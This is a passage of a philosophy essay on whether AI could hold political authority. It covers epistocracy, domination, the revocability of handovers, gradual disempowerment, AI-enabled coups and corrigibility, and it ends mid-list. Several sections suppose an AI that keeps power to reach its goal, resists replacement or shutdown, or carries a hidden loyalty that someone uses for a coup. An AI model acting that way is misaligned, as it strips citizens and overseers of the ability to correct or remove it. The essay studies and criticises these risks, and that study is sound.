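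Estlund therefore adds that a claim to know best can justify authority only if everyone with a qualified point of view could accept it. A point of view is qualified, roughly, if it is neither crazy nor vicious, even if it is mistaken. An atheist's objection to Catholic rule therefore counts even if the Pope is right about God, while a Nazi's objection to equal rights does not.

An AI that set limits on drug doses could probably meet this requirement, because published trial results should persuade any reasonable patient. An AI that chose between tax cuts and care for the old probably couldn't, because a reasonable person could accept that its forecasts are excellent and still doubt that it knows what old people deserve.

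Viehoff reports that critics doubt that there is a principled way to separate qualified from disqualified views, or that the requirement rules out every kind of epistocracy. Estlund thinks fairness can't be all that matters about voting, because tossing a coin would be just as fair and much cheaper. In his view, elections have authority partly because they tend to produce better decisions than a coin would. He compares them to jury trials, which are accurate enough that a jailer should respect a verdict even when it is wrong. Democracy need only be the most accurate method that all qualified points of view can accept. Estlund's defence of democracy would therefore favour a more accurate AI if they could all accept it.

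Estlund also thinks that an authority can bind people who never consented to it, if it would have been wrong of them to refuse. His example is a decent jury system in a place that has no criminal courts. A supporter of AI rule could likewise argue that it would be wrong to refuse an AI's authority to set dose limits if those limits would save thousands of lives.

*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes another defense of epistocracy, by the philosopher Jason Brennan. He argues that uninformed and irrational voters have no right to power over other people, not that experts have a right to rule. This might justify taking power from a badly informed electorate, but it doesn't show that an AI should have it. Well-informed voters would still be competent even if an AI made better decisions.

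Good results might still be a reason to appoint an AI to public office. Viehoff distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority has some other source. A finance minister may be appointed for her skill, but her powers come with the office, and an incompetent successor would have them too. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy is itself a form of epistocracy, and one that escapes the usual objections. Voters who want capable rulers are therefore not rejecting democracy. But if they chose an AI for its ability, its authority would come from their choice and would be subject to all the problems of consent and voting.

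### Objections that assume human rulers

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against "guardianship", meaning rule by people with superior knowledge. He thought guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than any group of people had ever shown. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a sufficiently advanced AI might have that knowledge.

An AI's virtue is harder to judge. An AI has no children to find jobs for and no estate to enlarge, so the most familiar kinds of corruption don't apply to it. But it could pursue a badly specified goal, or favour the company that trained it. Rost also cites a mathematical result that, under certain conditions, the best strategies for reaching a goal tend to involve gaining and keeping power. A system whose only goal was to shorten hospital queues might hold on to power because power helps to shorten them.

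Estlund worries about bias as well as selfishness. Educated people differ from everyone else in race, class and religion, and even if researchers correct for those differences, there may be others that nobody has noticed. An AI has no class or religion, but it learned from what people wrote, and some groups write much more than others. Estlund's objection applies as long as a reasonable citizen could suspect that the AI is biased, even without proof.

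The philosopher Thomas Christiano's objection depends less on human faults. He holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. A pensioner can see that she has one vote, just as her landlord does. If an AI chose between cutting taxes and funding care, it might give her interests the same weight as his, but she would have to trust that it had.

The government could publish the formula the system uses, but more than one formula treats people as equals. One might count every extra year of good health equally, which would often favour the young because they have more years left. Another might put the worst-off first, which could favour frail people in their eighties. People disagree about which is fair, and Christiano would want them to have an equal say in settling it.

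Hélène Landemore defends democracy by arguing that it makes better decisions. In Rost's summary, she argues that groups of people who think differently can do better by deliberating than even the most capable individual expert. For example, a pharmacologist who sets a sensible dose limit might not know that many patients take two brands containing the same drug, but a nurse would.

A simpler argument for large groups is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Estlund thinks there are fatal obstacles to applying the theorem to democracy. One problem is that voters who follow the same news don't judge independently. The same is true of 101 copies of one AI model, which would mostly repeat each other's mistakes.

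AI progress threatens Landemore's argument more than the others because hers depends on who decides better. Pournaras and colleagues say that deliberation produces solutions beyond those of generative AI alone, but that may not remain true. An AI ruler could also ask the nurse what she knows. The value of diverse groups is a good reason to consult many people, but it doesn't show that they should have the final say.

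### Reasons that citizens cannot follow

Danaher modelled his worry about opaque algorithms on Estlund's objection to epistocracy, so it applies even when an algorithm makes better decisions than people do. For example, a daughter can't point out a mistake in the system's decision to cut her father's home care if nobody can explain how it reached that decision.

Rost separates two causes of this problem. The first is opacity, where a system's owner keeps its reasoning secret or researchers lack the tools to inspect it. COMPAS, the software that scores American defendants, is a fairly simple statistical model, but its developer protected it as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing if they were warned about its limitations. Better laws and tools could remove opacity. The second cause is incomprehensibility, where people couldn't follow the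 reasoning even with full access. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a patient reader can follow it because she and the judge think in much the same way.

Rost expects a superintelligent ruler to be incomprehensible, because it would lose its advantage if it were limited to reasoning that people could follow. Rost overlooks the difference between finding an answer and checking it. A mathematician can often check a proof that she could never have found. An AI might discover a better way to organise home care by methods nobody understands, and then justify it with evidence that a parliamentary committee could examine. The committee would still need some assurance that the justification was honest, because a clever system could make a plausible case for almost any policy.

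### Rulers far more capable than the people they rule

Rost argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Citizens must be able to follow a government's reasons, notice when it abuses its power and judge how well it has done. No human ruler has ever been so much more capable than everyone else that they could not do these things.

To test the assumption, Rost imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution. It governs one limited area, such as enforcing treaties, under a constitution that lets people overrule the AI and requires them to renew its powers regularly. Rost also assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job. The table gives the results on six dimensions.

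| Dimension | What it requires | Problem with the AI | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for its right to rule | Citizens can't assess its reasons | Structural; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Effective public control over its power | People can't effectively contest what it does | Structural; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Power only where lower levels of government can't cope | Its success is always a reason to give it more to do | Structural; better design might help |
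| Resilience | Government that survives a failure | Everything depends on one system | Structural; better design might help |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to questions and penalties | Overseers can't evaluate its answers | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People's ability to correct it or shut it down | It may be able to resist | Depends on technical progress |

The four structural failures would remain however engineers built the system. Rost thinks it would tend to gain power because parliaments would give it new tasks after it did well at old ones, it would exceed its powers in an emergency and people would approve afterwards, and the limits of its area would be vague from the start. A system that enforced a fishing treaty, for example, might soon be settling disputes about ports and fuel.

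Rost also argues that separate safeguards would fail together if nobody could judge an AI's performance. A central bank's safeguards make up for each other's weaknesses. The bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor, check inflation for themselves and appoint someone else. The AI's published reasons would mean little, its answers to a committee would be impossible to assess, and legislators wouldn't know when to penalise it.

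One objection is that Rost takes the six dimensions largely from democratic theory, so an incomprehensible ruler was bound to fail. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same dimensions, which a rigged test wouldn't produce. The mixed results show that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligent AI could ever pass it. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the ruler well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so it is partly true by definition that the safeguards fail. This leaves open whether a particular AI would be beyond evaluation on a particular subject.

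People might also be able to use other AI systems to evaluate an AI far more capable than any person. Rost accepts that several systems with different goals could restrain each other, but leaves that arrangement to be discussed separately. Such systems would be a weaker safeguard if they shared training data or a supplier, because they might make the same mistakes.

### Whether a good track record is enough

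Raz's theory seems to avoid Rost's problem, because people can judge a ruler by its results without understanding how it thinks. Rost calls this the most promising route to legitimacy for AI but sees two difficulties. The AI's decisions would change so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it might learn to influence the measures people use to judge it.

Neither difficulty is serious for dose limits. A health service could test the AI's limits without knowing how the system chose them, by randomly assigning hospitals to use either those limits or the old ones and counting how many patients came to serious harm. If 40 in every 100,000 patients were seriously harmed under the old limits and 30 under the AI's, researchers would need about 550,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is feasible in a large country. An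 independent body could collect the figures and check a sample of deaths, in case the system had shifted harm to patients whom hospitals don't count.

A national budget is much harder to test. A country has only one each year, so a 20-year trial would give 20 results, and a war or a banking crisis could obscure the effect of the system's choices. The results would also be of little help in predicting how the system would handle emergencies that hadn't happened yet.

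Even perfect data wouldn't settle the choice between lower taxes and care. Suppose everyone knew that the AI's policy had kept 30,000 old people out of hospital and cost the average household £350 a year. Voters could still disagree about whether it was worth the money. Pournaras and colleagues similarly write that there is no established science for choosing what goal to optimise for. They add that data-driven government tends to neglect things that are hard to measure, such as friendship and trust.

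Rost thinks the problem gets worse as AI improves, because the AI may become the only one able to tell whether a measure captures what people value. That seems too pessimistic about drug doses, since patients know whether they are in pain, but it is more plausible for a policy whose effects on family life or trust take decades to appear.

This matters for authority because, as Viehoff shows, an expert can make up for a person's poor judgement only if she can identify the expert more easily than she can judge the question herself. If one company's AI recommended the tax cut and another's recommended more care, and both had excellent forecasting records, she would have to rely on her own view of what taxpayers owe to the old to decide which AI was the better judge of that question. Her neighbour, relying on his own view, might choose the other one.

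## Whether a people may give away its power to govern itself

Suppose every voter in a country freely and knowingly agrees to permanently give an AI system the final say over the budget, so that no later parliament or referendum can take it back. The system then governs well. Despite the free consent and good results, the agreement might still be void, because there may be rights that people can't give away even if they want to. Philosophers call such rights inalienable. Most democracies treat the vote this way. A voter may stay home on election day, but she may not sell her vote.

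Much of the argument about inalienable rights concerns an extreme case, a person who sells himself into slavery.

### Slavery contracts

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius thought that if one man can make himself a slave, a whole people can make itself subject to a king. The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), replied that neither agreement could be valid. He gave several reasons:

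- The people would get nothing for their freedom. A slave at least gets his keep, but a king lives off his subjects. If he offers them peace, there is peace in a dungeon too.
- The contract would be empty. A master can't owe anything to a slave whose every possession and right already belongs to the master.
- To renounce liberty "is to renounce being a man", because someone with no freedom of will can't act rightly or wrongly.

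The objection that people make a bad bargain when they give up self-government is weak against an AI that governs well, since they would get better decisions in return. The objection that such a contract is empty is stronger. If the AI controlled its own role, it could promise to keep every hospital open, but nobody could hold it to that promise. The objection that people would give up their humanity applies only to total submission. If an AI set only the government's budget, people would still choose their own jobs, spouses and religions.

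Rousseau also had an argument that covers partial submission. *The Social Contract* holds that sovereignty "can never be alienated", because it is the exercise of the general will, roughly what the people together want for the common good. A people may let someone else carry out its will, but not decide what it wills. By this standard, an AI could look for the cheapest way to reach parliament's goals but could not choose the goals. But Rousseau objected to elected lawmakers for the same reason, and said the English were free only while they were electing their parliament. Anyone who accepts parliaments needs an objection to permanent handovers that doesn't also apply to elected lawmakers.

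John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues against letting people sell themselves into slavery. Mill thought society should usually leave people alone in their own affairs, partly because a person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds the result at least bearable. But someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later choices, so staying with his master is no evidence that he wants to. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". He also doubted that any contract, except perhaps one about money, should leave people no way to change their minds.

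Mill's argument applies to a permanent handover, not to ordinary elections. If voters could end the AI system's role and chose not to, year after year, that would be some evidence that they were content with it. Once they had lost the power to end it, their tolerating it would not show whether they were content.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery, and answered, "I believe that it would." The reasoning is that if people own themselves, they may sell themselves.

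Philmore (1982) argues in *The Libertarian Case for Slavery* that workers already sell their labour by the day or the year, so it seems arbitrary to stop them selling it for life in return for lifelong security. The article is a spoof by David Ellerman, who explains in *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)* that he wanted to make liberals face the question. The spoof is still useful because even its mock defence of slavery contracts relies on a way out. Philmore makes the contract look acceptable by letting the worker leave whenever she likes if she pays damages, which is closer to a long job with a penalty for quitting than to slavery.

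In *Nozick, Self-Ownership, and the Problem of Self-Enslavement*, Layman reports that Nozick later said he had never been convinced by his own view that people may sell themselves into slavery, but couldn't see how to avoid it. Layman answers that people own themselves because they keep shaping their own lives, and that the value of doing so is a reason against letting anyone enslave a person, including the person herself.

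### When a whole people makes the contract

Even if Nozick was right that a person may sell himself into slavery, a majority that votes for a permanent AI ruler gives away the minority's share in governing as well as its own. Nozick's permission depends on the seller's own agreement, so it wouldn't cover a minority that voted against the change. Rousseau asks how a hundred people who want a master could have the right to vote on behalf of ten who don't. Mill thought that people should be free to do as they like in their own affairs, but not when they act for someone else.

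If a people votes unanimously to give up self-government, the voters give away only their own share of it and their children's. Rousseau held that parents may set conditions for their children's welfare but can't give them away permanently. An absolute government would therefore be legitimate only if each generation could accept or reject it, but then it would no longer be absolute.

A permanent handover of power takes away later voters' say as well as some of their options. This is a reply to the obvious objection that every generation binds the next when it borrows money, draws borders and builds nuclear power stations. If one generation floods a valley to make a reservoir, later voters can't have the valley back, but they can still decide who gets the water and what to build next.

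This difference is partly one of degree. A country that gave an AI permanent control of its parking fines would lose less self-government than one that borrowed so much that its lenders could dictate its spending. People can also lose a great deal of self-government in small steps, as might happen if they came to rely on AI a little at a time. Nozick tells a story in which people sell shares in their rights until the buyers have authority over them, and the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes it as an allegory of how state power grows.

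### Clauses that no majority may repeal

Some constitutions put certain principles beyond the reach of any vote. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, forbids amendments that would affect any of the following:

- the division of the country into federal states
- the states' participation, in principle, in making laws
- the principles in Article 1, which protects human dignity, and Article 20, under which Germany is a democracy and all state authority comes from the people.

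Other amendments need two-thirds of both houses of parliament, but no majority is large enough for these.

The drafters had seen a parliament give its power away. In March 1933 the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The vote was hardly free, since stormtroopers were in the building and the police had arrested many communist members. The act was supposed to expire after four years, but the regime kept renewing it.

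Giving an AI system permanent control of the budget would very probably be unlawful in Germany. In a 2011 ruling on the rescue of the euro, the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament may not transfer its responsibility for the budget to others through open-ended authorisations. The judges were thinking of European arrangements, but their reasoning seems to apply to AI systems too.

Article 79(3) limits self-government in order to protect it. A German born in 2000 can't vote to end democracy, because an assembly decided the matter half a century before her birth. It isn't obvious why one generation may bind the next to elections if it may not bind the next to an AI. Rousseau would have rejected both commitments, because he thought that no fundamental law can bind a people, not even the social contract. He reasoned that someone who makes a contract with himself can always release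 himself from it.

Mill's argument suggests a better answer. A ban on slavery contracts removes one option to protect a person's freedom to make later choices. Similarly, a clause that protects elections stops voters from abolishing them so that they can keep changing their minds about everything else. But this doesn't justify all of Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, since Germans could abolish their federal states and still govern themselves. Article 146 may also offer a way around these limits, since the Basic Law lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers dispute whether a new one could drop the protected principles.

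A country could also use an unamendable clause to make an AI's role permanent. The legal device would be the same, so the case for or against such a clause depends on whether it keeps later choices open.

### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit and other "republican" philosophers say a person is unfree when someone else dominates him, which means having the power to interfere with him even if they never use it. The name "republican" comes from an old tradition of thought about free citizens, not from the American party. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him but could do so at any moment. On a common view of freedom, the slave is free because nobody stops him from doing what he wants, yet he has good reason to watch the master's moods and keep him happy.

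In Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the people subject to it don't control it. An alcoholic might give a friend the key to her drinks cabinet so that he can keep it locked. He doesn't dominate her if she can get the key back by asking, because she then controls what he does. But if he would keep it whatever she said, he dominates her in this small matter, even though she gave him the key.

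People who consented to a master can still be dominated by him, because domination depends on who controls his power now, not on how he got it. If an AI system's role is permanent, a voter who supported it in 2030 and regrets it in 2040 is in the same position as one who opposed it all along.

Elections don't obviously give each person control either. Nozick's *The Tale of the Slave* (1974) begins with a slave at the mercy of a brutal master. The master becomes kinder, then divides work and goods fairly among his slaves. By the end, ten thousand people vote on what the slave must do, and he has one vote among theirs. Nozick asks at what point the man stopped being a slave. Pettit would say that the master's kindness didn't make him any less a slave, that having control over the decisions might, and that one vote in ten thousand isn't enough control. Citizens also need ways, such as courts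 and public debate, to challenge particular decisions.

According to Hamilton, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms could make people freer in Pettit's sense, because an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion and isn't affected by hunger or pride. A woman claiming benefits would no longer have to please a bad-tempered caseworker. But Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must have equal influence over the people behind the algorithm, or it may just pass on its creators' will. A permanent handover would fail this condition if the supplier could still change the system but voters could not.

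### Whether a friendly superintelligence would be our master

The most direct application of Pettit's idea to AI concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Many researchers who fear it hope to make it "friendly", so that it cares about human welfare. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would not be enough, since "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's reasoning in numbered premises, which come to this:

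1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us, whether or not it ever does so.
4. Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The third premise is Pettit's, and Sparrow mainly defends the fourth. A friendly AI that interfered only in our interests would still resemble a benevolent dictator. Sparrow argues that even an AI that consulted us first and then carried out our wishes would not be enough, because people must also be able to remove their government. In Sparrow's view, the ultimate check on rulers is the people's ability to overthrow them, and a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt.

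Engineers might instead try to build an AI that could never want to act against us. Sparrow doubts that they could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would be an agent. He also worries that its fixed idea of our interests would come to differ from our own.

He adds Pettit's test of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Humans living under a superintelligence would have reason to please it, as cats and dogs please the people who feed them.

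An AI that obeyed people perfectly would create a different problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, agree that a sufficiently intelligent system could probably dominate humanity if that were its goal. But they point out that if the system fully pursued its controllers' goals, those few people could use it to take control of everyone else.

Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet, though he calls this a threat rather than a promise. If only a superintelligence could stop a plague that would otherwise kill everyone, most people would probably choose domination. His argument shows that domination is a serious loss, but not that it is worse than every alternative.

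### Luck's comparison with God

Luck tests the argument by putting God in the place of the AI. Many philosophers conceive of God as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or face him as an equal. So if Sparrow is right, we should not want God to exist. Anyone who finds that conclusion hard to accept has to reject one of the premises.

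Luck rejects the first, arguing that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. Luck imagines a future in which humanity, made rich and decadent by AI, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one version, the AI can't act against human wishes and the attack goes ahead. In the other, the AI stops it. Luck considers the second future better, although the AI in it dominates us. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some dominating power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of the care and intimacy they need.

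The comparison with God won't persuade everyone. Some atheists are glad there is no all-powerful ruler, and they can accept Sparrow's conclusion about both God and AI. God is also good by definition, whereas people would have to find out whether an AI was good. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that philosophers dispute whether very intelligent beings would all arrive at the right values, and that a superintelligence which recognised those values might still not act on them. Wanting something to exist is also different from giving it political office, since someone could be glad that a kind and powerful alien civilisation exists without wanting it to govern her.

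The example of the alien war also gives only limited support, because the AI interferes to protect third parties whom humanity is about to kill. It may be good for an AI to be able to stop a people from committing atrocities against others, but that doesn't justify letting it decide how they divide money between their own schools and hospitals. The comparison with parents is limited too, since parents' power is supposed to end when their children grow up, and Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are.

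*There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* (Koutsakis and Giannakaki, 2024), a published reply to Luck, calls this approach highly problematic if we understand how the AI works, and even more so if we don't. The second case does look worse, because people who couldn't follow the AI's reasoning couldn't tell whether it was dominating them for the right reasons. Luck doesn't claim that it would be, and is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

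### An AI that voters can dismiss, and one that they can't

Two hypothetical countries have identical AI systems that produce identical budgets every year. Voters in the first country can dismiss the system at any election, while in the second nobody can ever dismiss it. The table shows how each argument applies to both countries.

| Argument | Voters can dismiss it | Nobody can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
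| Rousseau | Wrong if the AI chooses the goals; acceptable if it only carries them out | Void, because the people have submitted to another sovereign |
| Mill | Acceptable; keeping the AI is some evidence that people want it | Much like a slavery contract |
| Nozick | Not a sale of freedom, so his argument isn't needed | Binding at most on people who each agreed |
| Sparrow | Not domination by the AI, if voters could really remove it | Domination, however good the budgets are |
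| Luck | Little or no loss of freedom to justify | A loss of freedom, acceptable only if the AI interferes for the right reasons |

The power to dismiss the system makes a large difference, but it protects majorities better than minorities. Suppose the AI stops paying for a drug that 2,000 people with a rare disease need. They will never have enough votes to dismiss it. If they also have no court or tribunal to appeal to, the system and the majority that keeps it have a power over them that they can't control. In Pettit's terms they are dominated, just as they would be by a parliament that ignored them.

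In the other country, nobody can dismiss the system. If that is only because a law forbids it, the people could still ignore the law and stop obeying the system, as La Boétie urged the subjects of tyrants to do. They would keep the check that Sparrow considers ultimate, though they would have to break the law to use it. If the system could defeat any attempt to remove it, they would lose even that check.

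Luck's argument gives only limited support to an AI that nobody can dismiss. While voters are content with the system, a country that can dismiss it gets the same budgets as one that cannot. Permanence helps only when voters would have wrongly dismissed the system, for example because they resented a necessary tax rise or wanted to stop feeding an unpopular minority. Voters will sometimes misuse the power to dismiss a good ruler. But a court that could strike down the worst budgets would protect the minority without making the AI permanent.

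The risk that the system goes wrong counts against that benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an update or an unnoticed flaw makes it act against the public's interests. Over 50 years, the chance of this happening at least once is about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). If voters couldn't dismiss the system, they might be stuck with bad budgets permanently rather than until the next election.

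## Whether a handover could be taken back

The power to dismiss an AI system protects voters only if they could really use it. Revocability, the public's ability to take authority back in law and in practice, depends on three tests:

- **Law:** there is a lawful way to end the system's role.
- **Capacity:** people can switch the system off and govern without it.
- **Wish:** people can still come to want the authority back, and can say so.

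A country can fail any one of these tests and pass the other two. In one country, the treasury might still employ people who could write a budget, and most voters might want them to, but it would be illegal because the constitution makes the AI's role permanent. In another, a one-line repeal could end the AI's role, and voters may be angry about hospital closures, but the last officials who knew how to draft a budget have retired. In a third, repeal is easy and the treasury is well staffed, but voters don't know the AI is doing badly because they get nearly all their information about the budget from it.

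A contented public passes the test of wish if voters have compared the AI with the alternatives and prefer it. The public fails if voters would seem content however badly the AI governed. That could happen because nobody would tell them it was governing badly, because they were afraid to complain, or because each of them wrongly thought everyone else approved, like the officials in Kuran's trap.

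### Authority that people took back

For centuries, the Roman republic gave one man almost unlimited power in emergencies and got it back afterwards. A dictator could serve for at most six months and was meant to preserve the constitution rather than change it. Rost gives the classic example of Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have faced consequences for refusing.

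The six-month limit failed once a dictator had an army loyal to him. Sulla won a civil war in 82 BC, and a frightened assembly made him dictator with no time limit. He resigned a few years later, but nobody could have forced him to. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and a group of senators murdered him within weeks. The Romans then abolished the dictatorship, but less than twenty years later Augustus was ruling them without the title. They still had officials who could run a republic, and plenty of people who wanted one, but the law no longer restrained anyone who commanded enough soldiers.

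Central banks are a milder case. Many parliaments let them set interest rates without asking ministers, and how easily a parliament can change this depends on where the rules are written. New Zealand's parliament told its central bank in 2018 to support employment as well as stable prices, then dropped the employment goal in 2023. The European Central Bank's independence is in the EU treaties, which can change only if every member state agrees. Finding people able to do the work is less of a problem, because finance ministries, commercial banks and universities employ thousands of economists who could help set interest rates.

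Britain's withdrawal from the EU shows how much work and money it can take to take authority back, even when the law allows it and a majority has voted for it. The EU treaties let any member leave, and 52% of voters chose to leave in June 2016. But the EU had run Britain's trade policy since the 1970s, so hardly any British officials had negotiated a trade deal, and the government brought in a New Zealander as its chief trade negotiation adviser. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that at the peak 22,000 civil servants were working on the withdrawal, and that departments had spent at least £4.4 billion on preparations. EU rules applied until the end of 2020, and routine physical checks on many foods from the EU began only in 2024.

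Britain did all this with its own courts, tax office and treasury still working. It could also hire people from countries that had kept control of their own trade policy. A country that wanted to take its budget back from an AI could hire such people only if some other countries still wrote their own budgets.

### How a government forgets how to govern

Dependency on an AI system can grow without anyone deciding on it. Suppose a ministry has 1,000 trained officials when an AI takes over the budget. Each year 10% of those remaining leave, and the ministry doesn't replace them because the AI does their work. After ten years, about 349 are left (1,000 × 0.9^10).

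Suppose also that writing a budget without the AI takes 600 trained officials. If the ministry changes its mind, every four officials can train one newcomer a year. That adds 25%, but 10% still leave, so the staff grows by 15% a year.

| Years since the AI took over | Trained officials left | Years needed to get back to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 590 | 1 |
| 10 | 349 | 4 |
| 20 | 122 | 12 |

Waiting twice as long makes the recovery take three times as long, because the ministry also loses the people who could train others. In practice, recovery would probably take even longer, since officials who stay but no longer write budgets forget how.

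Besides staffing, dependence on the supplier is a problem. Wuttke and colleagues point out that the standard theory of delegation assumes the principal can make the agent a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A government that rents its AI from an outside company often can't, and the money it has already spent on the system makes leaving even harder.

Other institutions also adapt to the system. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how routines, sunk costs and the need to coordinate lock societies into a technology, often more than its technical merits do. An example is the width of British railway tracks, which Parliament settled in 1846 after a long fight between companies. If every hospital, council and pension fund planned its spending in the AI's format, a treasury that went back to human budgeting would have to persuade them all to change too.

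In experiments, people dislike this kind of dependency when they read about it. But a ministry that stops hiring doesn't make the news, so voters may not find out about the dependency until they want the authority back.

### When an agent becomes too useful to dismiss

Rulers have always depended on people who know more than they do, and governments do most of their work through intermediaries such as agencies and contractors. *Competence versus control* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting problem the governor's dilemma. A competent intermediary is hard to control because the government needs what it provides and fears the trouble it could cause, but tight control makes it less competent.

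If an AI set budgets, parliament might require that a committee be able to check every figure within ten days. Parliament would keep control but give up any improvement that depended on calculations too complex to check. Without the rule, the budgets might get better, but the committee would no longer know when to step in. Wuttke and colleagues apply this dilemma to AI and warn that a large enough gap in competence can reverse the relationship, leaving the principal dependent on its agent.

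Somebody could use this power even if the AI doesn't want it. For example, the AI's supplier could double the price in the year the last human budget team retired, and the treasury would probably pay.

But competence alone doesn't give an agent this much leverage. A surgeon knows far more than her patient, but the patient can go to another surgeon. An agent has this leverage over the government only when the government has no one else to turn to, and the government can partly prevent that.

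### If rulers no longer need people

La Boétie's remedy for tyranny was for subjects to stop serving the tyrant. It would fail against a ruler whose machines could grow his food, earn his money and fight his wars.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could bring this about without anyone planning it. They say states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and that this need may matter more than votes. They point to "rentier states", which live largely off income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their people because they need little tax from them.

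AI could weaken the state's need for people in several ways:

- Taxes on the profits of AI companies could replace taxes on wages.
- Software could replace officials, including those who would refuse an unlawful order.
- Surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Each ministry would automate to save money, and each country would do so to keep up with its rivals. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to write them, and would face fewer consequences for ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues add that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could backfire because people would rely on the state for income when it no longer needed them.

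If AI automated most of the state and the economy, people who had handed over political authority would also have lost their usual means of forcing a government to give it back. An AI that set only the budget would not have this effect, because the country would still need nurses, soldiers and taxpayers.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster almost without opposition. Their account includes the processes that worsen the loss of influence but leaves out those that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička thinks the people who lose work to AI will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States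 to take different paths, which makes a permanent loss of control everywhere less likely.

These are good reasons to expect resistance, but they don't show that the protesters would win. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites. Those soldiers could have refused to go, and automation would remove that possibility. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while the state still needs the people who are resisting. Jedlička also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on AI and who would defend it, like the people who lived off La Boétie's tyrant.

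The comparison with oil states has exceptions too. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it was already a stable democracy, though it also still taxes its people heavily. An automated state would also depend on people for as long as they run the power stations and chip factories and repair the machines. A few thousand technicians might be able to stop such a state faster than a million peasants could have stopped a king, but a government would also find it easier to watch or bribe so few people.

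### Using AI to seize power

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that nobody intends. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), consider people who seize power on purpose. In the past, a coup leader needed soldiers to follow him and officials to keep the country running, and some of them might refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help him do without them:

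- A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that were loyal to him personally.
- Someone at an AI company could hide a secret loyalty in a system that the army or the government then adopted.
- A small group could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A handover could make a coup easier, because the AI would already have lawful authority. Anyone who secretly controlled an AI that set the budget could cut the courts' funding and raise the army's pay, and officials would carry out the orders because they were used to obeying the AI.

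The plotters would need AI that could do most of what soldiers and officials do, and their opponents would have to lack anything as good. If parliament, the courts and other countries had similar systems, they might discover the plot or resist it, so Davidson and colleagues recommend giving them access. They also want AI systems in government to refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts to test those systems for hidden loyalties.

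### Whether the AI would accept correction

A country could pass all three tests on paper and still have an AI that doesn't let people switch it off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown, even when it could avoid them. They worry that a capable system won't be corrigible by default. A system that held on to power to shorten hospital queues would have the same reason to resist a vote to replace it.

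A simple budgeting program couldn't do anything about such a vote. Rost is concerned with systems that could, and considers several reasons why one might still give way:

- It might value being open to correction. But giving an AI exactly the values that people intend is itself an unsolved problem.
- Engineers might build limits that it couldn't get around. Nobody has shown how to do this for a system far more capable than its makers.
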